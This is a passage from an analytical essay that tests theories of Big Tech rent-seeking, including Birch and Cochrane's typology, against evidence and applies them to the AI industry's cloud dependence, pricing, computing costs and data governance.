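This evidence doesn't settle how much of the five companies' income is rent. In the Bennett School post *Can rentier capitalism explain big tech?*, Gilbert (2021) applies a strict test. A rentier must control something scarce, charge arbitrary prices for it, have customers who cannot go elsewhere, and do harm. Apple's and Google's app stores meet the test because developers have no other way to reach phone users, but Facebook's advertising does not, because advertisers have substitutes. Gilbert himself moved more of a company's marketing budget to Google, television and direct mail when Facebook's prices rose from 2014.

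Substitutes limit a rent but do not eliminate it. Ricardo's farmer can choose a worse field, but he still pays extra for the good one. If $100 of Facebook adverts brings in as many customers as $130 of television adverts, Facebook can raise its price by up to 30% before the advertiser leaves. Gilbert's decision to switch shows that this ceiling exists, but Facebook could still have been earning rent below it. One of his substitutes was also Google, and Stan puts Google's and Meta's combined share of digital advertising at about 57% in 2023.

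Gilbert also objects that data is not a resource like oil. Birch has since accepted that personal data might not be the "new oil", because it is more ambiguous and fluid.

In New Left Review, Evgeny Morozov argues against the theory of "techno-feudalism", which holds that tech companies live off rent much as feudal lords did. He sees Google as an ordinary capitalist company that produces search results. He compares it with Spotify, which lost $810 million in 2020 while Google's parent earned $41 billion. Both give a service away and sell adverts alongside it, but Spotify pays for music, while Google does not pay for most of the web pages it indexes. Any company with enough money could build an index, and Morozov does not think that high costs alone create a rent. He also asks why a rentier would spend $27.5 billion on research and development, as Google's parent did in 2020.

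Birch and Cochrane expect companies to work hard at constructing their rents, so that question is less of a problem for them than for anyone who pictures rentiers as idle. A company can spend heavily on research to keep rivals out. The point about free web pages could even support their account. Publishers may let Google use their pages for nothing because Google controls their access to readers, which would be an enclave rent paid in kind. Morozov himself concedes that Google's data holdings "merit a discussion of rent".

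Stan offers the broadest evidence on investment. He compares the five companies with 479 other large US firms outside finance and property. Between 2008 and 2023, the five spent on average 7.4% to 13.8% of their revenue on research and development, against about 2.3% for the others. In 2023 they put 9.1% of revenue into buildings, equipment and other physical capital, against 6.2%. The comparison group includes industries that do little research, which weakens the research comparison. Drug or software companies would be a fairer match. Stan concludes that the five are capitalist monopolies that combine rent with productive investment. But he classifies advertising as rent on theoretical grounds, so his finding that it brought in 25.8% of their revenue in 2023 does not measure how much of that revenue was rent.

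Birch and Cochrane have a reply to all three critics. Gilbert and, in a different way, Morozov distinguish rent from the income of a normal competitive business. Birch and Cochrane reject that baseline because they think people make both markets and rents through law, technology and valuation. On their view, a company collects rent when it extends its control over an asset and earns money from that control, even if it has competitors or a large research budget.

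The reply is consistent, but it leaves the rent unmeasurable. It also makes Birch and Cochrane's claim very hard to test, because almost any successful company controls some asset and earns money from it. And it makes the best legal evidence in their favour, Mehta's finding that Google overcharged advertisers, harder for them to rely on, because that finding depends on the comparison with competitive prices that they reject.

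To avoid this problem, Baines and Hager measure "rentierization" instead of rent. Rentierization occurs when a company's profit margin rises while its payments to shareholders grow relative to its investment in physical capital. Companies publish all of these figures. Apple would probably count as a rentierizing company because it buys back its shares and owns few factories. Amazon probably would not, because it spends enormous amounts on warehouses and data centres, although it is a leading case in Birch and Cochrane's account. The measure does not distinguish a company that builds data centres to keep competitors out from one that builds them to serve customers better.

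### Algorithmic attention rents

The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly and the economists Ilan Strauss and Mariana Mazzucato have proposed a narrower theory, "algorithmic attention rents", that is easier to measure. In this theory, the scarce thing a platform controls is its users' attention, not their data. People cannot look through millions of products, so they trust the platform to put the best ones first. The platform can abuse that trust by giving the top places to whoever pays.

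This can be measured on Amazon, because the company has its own algorithm for ranking products by price, quality and popularity. O'Reilly reports that 16 of the first 20 products on a typical results page were adverts. Users still tended to click on whatever was at the top. The most-clicked sponsored products were 17% more expensive than the unpaid ones and 33% lower in Amazon's own ranking.

This approach compares what Amazon shows its customers with what Amazon's own algorithm would have recommended, so it has the advantage of not needing a hypothetical competitive market. It also gives Birch and Cochrane a much better example of an owner bending its own rules than the advertisers' suit against Facebook.

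The 17% is roughly what customers overpay if the sponsored and unpaid products are equally good, not the size of Amazon's rent. If the unpaid product costs $20, the sponsored one costs $23.40, and the customer loses about $3.40. Amazon gains the advertising fee, which may be more or less than $3.40 and may come partly out of the seller's profit. Amazon also writes the algorithm that serves as the benchmark. If it made the unpaid results worse, the gap would shrink and the measured harm would fall, although customers would be worse off. The method also requires an unpaid ranking for comparison, so it cannot show how much of Apple's 30% commission is rent.

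## What does the typology imply for concentration in AI?

In the Big Tech article, Birch and Cochrane wrote about "algorithmic decision-making", meaning systems such as those that rank web pages or score people, but not about AI. The article came out a year and a half before ChatGPT. Birch has since made some claims about AI, but most of what the four rents imply for AI companies has to be inferred.

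### What Birch has said about AI

Writing without Cochrane, Birch argued in a 2023 briefing on personal data that the five companies hold so much of it that they have "a huge first-mover advantage" in developing AI, which needs large datasets for training. He made the same point in York University's *Report tackles big tech, personal data collection ahead of Canada's competition policy* (2023), which announced a report he had written with 'Damola Adediji. According to York, large data holdings can make a product more useful, which attracts more users, whom the company can then lock in.

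Birch's book *Data Enclaves* (2023) goes further. According to its description on New Books Network, Big Tech "controls the future development of key technologies like artificial intelligence". Bilal's (2025) review, *Birch K (2023) Data Enclaves*, covers the book's main claims. Birch argues that much of Big Tech's innovation is "parasitic", because it locks users in and gets round regulation instead of creating public value, and that "pseudo-markets" run by a few companies are replacing real ones.

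*There are no markets anymore* (Birch, 2023) uses Google's advertising auctions as an example of a pseudo-market. Google told websites that it sold their advertising space in second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. With bids of $19, $18 and $9, the price would be $18, and the website would get $14.40 after Google's 20% fee. Texas and other states allege that Google secretly dropped the second-highest bid from some auctions, so the website got 80% of $9, or $7.20. Google allegedly kept the difference and used it to help advertisers who bought through its own tools. Nobody outside Google could see this, because Google ran the auction and held all the information.

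Bilal, who is also at York University, mostly praises the book but finds it light on evidence beyond a few cases, such as Google's advertising system and Tinder's discriminatory prices. He also notes that it barely covers the Global South. The limited evidence matters more for AI, because rigged auctions and unfair prices may show that a company can exploit what it knows about people, but not that this knowledge helps it train a better AI model.

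### Enclave rents: clouds and models

AI companies need enormous amounts of computing power, and many rent it from cloud providers. The cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell their own AI, so an AI company may depend on a competitor for its most important input. Tan and Thelen (2026), in *Cloud Capitalism and the AI Transition*, call the few dominant cloud firms a "choke point" in the economy.

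The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that competition in cloud services is not working well. Amazon and Microsoft each have 30% to 40% of UK spending, which totalled £10.5 billion in 2024, according to Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe as CMA concludes UK cloud market* (2025). TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft* puts Google's share at 5% to 10% and reports that fewer than 1% of customers switch providers each year.

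Customers may stay with a cloud provider because they are satisfied, but the CMA also found specific obstacles to switching. Providers charge "egress fees" when customers move data out. If the fee were 5 cents per gigabyte, a company with a million gigabytes would pay $50,000 to leave, plus the cost of rewriting any software that works only with its old provider. Microsoft's licensing rules also make its business software more expensive to run on rival clouds. These obstacles match Birch and Cochrane's idea of enclave rents almost exactly, though the CMA investigated the whole cloud market, which TechRadar notes AI had not yet changed much.

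The relationship with large AI companies is less one-sided. Tan and Thelen find that cloud firms collaborate with their partners more than older platforms did, and dominate them less. Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic. A cloud firm that invests in an AI company can get some of the money back by renting computers to it, but also comes to depend on the company's success.

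An AI company can have an enclave too. Many developers build products on a model they access over the internet, and the model's owner can raise the price, withdraw the model or launch a competing product. Companies with popular software can also bundle AI with it, as Microsoft does with its Copilot assistant in Word and Excel. A customer who already pays for the bundle has less reason to buy a separate assistant, even a slightly better one.

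### Expected monopoly rents: losses now, margins later

The idea of expected monopoly seems to suit companies that raise huge sums while losing money. Theine and Bettin, in *Becoming a State Project*, describe generative AI companies that lock in users and shape technical standards while still earning less from a customer than it costs to serve them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* points to speculative valuations, persistent operating losses and unprecedented capital spending. Birch (2025), in *Move fast and break things the wrong approach to AI policy*, wrote that the political economy of generative AI "doesn't make sense" and that very few organizations were seeing productivity benefits. The blurb for one of his talks, in York University's *Birch Research Group*, refers to a "scam stage of capitalism" in which hype creates more wealth than innovation does, though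 it doesn't mention AI by name.

OpenAI and Anthropic already have paying customers, so their value doesn't rest only on what investors believe about the future. But a company with revenue can still lose money. Suppose an AI company earns $100 from customers, spends $60 on computing to serve them and spends $70 on training its next model. It makes $40 on its current business but loses $30 overall. It can't stop training while its rivals continue, because customers would leave for their better models. If most rivals gave up, it could train less often or charge more, so an investor counting on that outcome is paying for an expected monopoly.

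An investor could instead expect the market to grow. Under the earlier valuation formula, with a 10% return and 3% growth, a company worth $1 trillion needs a yearly cash flow of $70 billion. It could earn that by keeping 70% of $100 billion in revenue, which probably requires a monopoly, or 20% of $350 billion, which might not. Investors have also backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, as they did with Uber and Lyft. The two AI companies can't both have a monopoly, although they could share a market with few other competitors.

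In AI, companies use cheap capital to build infrastructure, whereas Birch and Cochrane describe companies that use it to buy competitors. In *There are no markets anymore*, Birch points out that Big Tech used the low interest rates after 2008 to build data centres and lay high-speed cables, while many other companies bought back their own shares. This construction adds to the world's supply of computing power, so it can benefit customers even if the builder aims to dominate.

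### Engagement rents: when the best users lose money

Birch and Cochrane's most valuable user is the one who engages most. Showing one more post to a Facebook user costs almost nothing and creates another chance to show an advert. Every answer from an AI model uses computing power, so a heavy user on a flat-rate subscription can cost more than they pay. In this invented example, each request costs the company 4 cents:

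| Requests per month | Cost to the company | Surplus at a flat $20 | Surplus at 6 cents per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $2 | $18 | $1 |
| 300 | $12 | $8 | $6 |
| 1,000 | $40 | −$20 | $20 |

With a flat fee, the company profits most from people who pay but rarely use the service, as gyms do. Heavy users become the most profitable again if the company charges per request or earns more than 4 cents per request from adverts. It can also keep the flat fee and cap usage, which either makes the heaviest users profitable again or drives them away.

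Heavy users may be worth keeping at a loss if their requests help to improve the model. *Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch 2026) distinguishes data that a company already has from "feedback loops", in which using a product generates new data. A programmer who corrects an AI model's code a hundred times a day supplies much more feedback than someone who asks for a recipe once a month. If the company can train on those corrections, her subscription is worth more than $20 a month to it. But this doesn't make the surplus a rent. If five companies offer equally good models, competition will push the 6-cent price back towards 4 cents.

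### Reflexivity rents: changing limits and gaming answers

AI companies can change their rules much as Uber can change its take rate. If a company cuts the monthly allowance on a $20 plan from 300 requests to 200, the price per request rises from 6.7 cents to 10 cents, although the advertised price stays the same. Such a cut is sometimes a response to higher costs, but it is closer to a rent when customers who have built their work around the product can't easily leave.

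Outsiders can exploit AI systems too. A shop owner who used to rewrite her pages to rank higher in a search engine can now rewrite them to get an AI assistant to recommend her products. The stakes may be higher, because a search page lists many shops and an assistant may name only one. Someone could also buy a flat-rate subscription and resell access to several people, so that the provider serves heavy use at a price meant for light use. As with click farms, it is doubtful whether such gains are rents, because a competitor can copy the trick.

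### How concentrated is the AI market?

The main reason to expect concentration is cost. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, found large economies of scale and scope in foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Training is expensive, but a company pays for it only once, however many customers use the model. If training costs $1 billion and each answer costs 1 cent, a company that sells 100 billion answers pays 2 cents per answer, while a competitor that sells 10 billion pays 11 cents. Economies of scope arise because the same model can write code, translate and answer legal questions, so a company that serves all three markets can spread the training cost over more sales.

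In the working-paper version, Korinek and Vipra examined two dangers. The market could "tip", meaning that one company's lead reinforces itself until that company has nearly all the customers. AI companies could also integrate vertically, by combining with their suppliers or with the businesses that sell to consumers. *AI monopolies*, Economic Policy's summary of the study, gives microchips and data as examples of what those suppliers provide.

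Korinek and Vipra also described fierce competition. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, a summary of their paper, cites a newcomer that reached the top within 17 months and "Bertrand-like" pricing, in which companies with similar products keep undercutting each other. This pricing is good for customers in the short run but can lead to concentration. In the example above, it would push the price towards 1 cent per answer, so no company would recover the $1 billion spent on training. Some companies would have to leave the market, find other funding or make their models different enough to charge more.

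OpenAI and Anthropic lead the field in AI, and neither is among the five Big Tech companies Birch and Cochrane study. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that Big Tech controls AI, although both have taken money from companies among the five.

Cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also help keep prices down. They matter to companies like the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which has offered its users models from Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which sell competing coding tools. Such a company is exposed to the enclave rent described above, and an open model gives it an alternative that nobody can withdraw.

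Open models do less to weaken the cloud providers. A company that downloads a free model still needs computers to run it, and will often rent them from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. If models become cheap and interchangeable, more of the profit could go to whoever owns the data centres. Computing could then be concentrated even though the market for models is competitive.

### Does computing power now matter more than personal data?

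Birch's claim that personal data gives Big Tech a first-mover advantage in AI has not held up well. OpenAI and Anthropic had no search engine, social network or phone operating system when they started, and Meta's records of what billions of people like did not put it ahead of them. Language models learn mainly from large amounts of text and code, much of it from the public web, and records of which adverts people clicked on are of little use for teaching a model to program.

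Computing power is a better candidate than data for the scarce asset. In Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (2025), Korinek estimated that the effective computing power used to train AI models grows tenfold each year. Few companies can keep paying for that growth. Korinek also discussed concerns about a "data wall", a shortage of new training data. A shortage would normally favour companies that already hold data, but he noted that companies might get round it with synthetic data, which AI models generate. Those with enough computing power could then make some of the data they lack. Birch called computing capacity "a huge entry barrier" in *There are no markets anymore*, though he meant the capacity to analyse personal data.

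Unlike the supply of land, the supply of computing power can grow, because manufacturers can build more factories when chips become expensive, even if that takes years. The gains from owning chips during a shortage are therefore closer to Marshall's short-term advantages than to Ricardo's rent on the best field. They could last longer if the owners of today's data centres use their lead to tie customers in before the shortage ends.

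Personal data could also become more important as AI products change. Radsch argues that market power increasingly comes from shaping how future data is generated and who can get it, more than from accumulating datasets. An assistant that arranges someone's travel needs access to their email, calendar and payments, and Apple, Google and Microsoft already control many of the systems that hold these. They could give their own assistants easier access to these systems than competitors' assistants get. Birch may therefore be right about the importance of personal data for selling assistants, even if he was wrong about its importance for training models.

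### What would antitrust and data governance change?

Birch and Cochrane conclude that competition policy "does not solve the problem of Big Tech" and call for new policies on the contracts and standards that it leaves in place. For example, if a court forced a cloud provider to sell its stake in an AI company, the AI company's customers would still have to accept whatever terms it set on their conversations, usage limits and right to leave.

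Birch and Cochrane draw the line between competition policy and contracts too sharply, as the UK cloud case shows. Egress fees and software licences are contract terms, and the CMA objected to them because they restrict competition. Its investigators recommended that it consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it impose rules on their conduct. Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments to address cloud market* reports that the CMA then held off in return for the companies' promises to act on egress fees and interoperability. A competition regulator can therefore change private rules, although here it relied on the companies' cooperation. It still wouldn't normally object to a term that is bad for privacy but has no effect on competition.

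Birch's own proposals concern data. In his 2023 briefing, he rejects paying people individually for their data, because one person's data is worth little and companies can infer things about people from what others share. *There are no markets anymore* considers central data trusts, perhaps run by governments, and local cooperatives whose members decide together how others may use their data. Birch acknowledges that trusts would not necessarily keep Big Tech away from the data and that cooperatives would take a lot of work to run. The briefing also describes a proposal by the health-data scholar Barbara Prainsack to let a company use a trust's data only if the use has "a direct and identifiable societal benefit".

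For AI, such a test would be most useful where a trust holds data that companies can't get elsewhere. A trust with millions of hospital records could let a company train a diagnostic model on condition that public hospitals get the model at cost. The same trust would have much less influence over a general-purpose model trained on the public web. Trusts that shared data equally could even favour the largest companies, which have the most computing power to use it.

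Other authors propose measures that fit AI more closely. *Agrarian Justice*, Thomas Paine's 1797 pamphlet, argued that landowners owe the community a ground rent because the earth originally belonged to everyone. *AI automation is enclosure*, which quotes Paine, argues for a "data rent" modelled on ground rent. A collective payment would avoid Birch's objection to pricing each person's data separately, but companies would still control their models. Riley (2025), in *Governing AI starts with giving users control over their data*, calls for data portability, so that people can take their personal data from one AI service to another. That would make it easier to leave an assistant that has learned someone's habits over several years, but it wouldn't help a company that can't afford the computing power to build a competing assistant.
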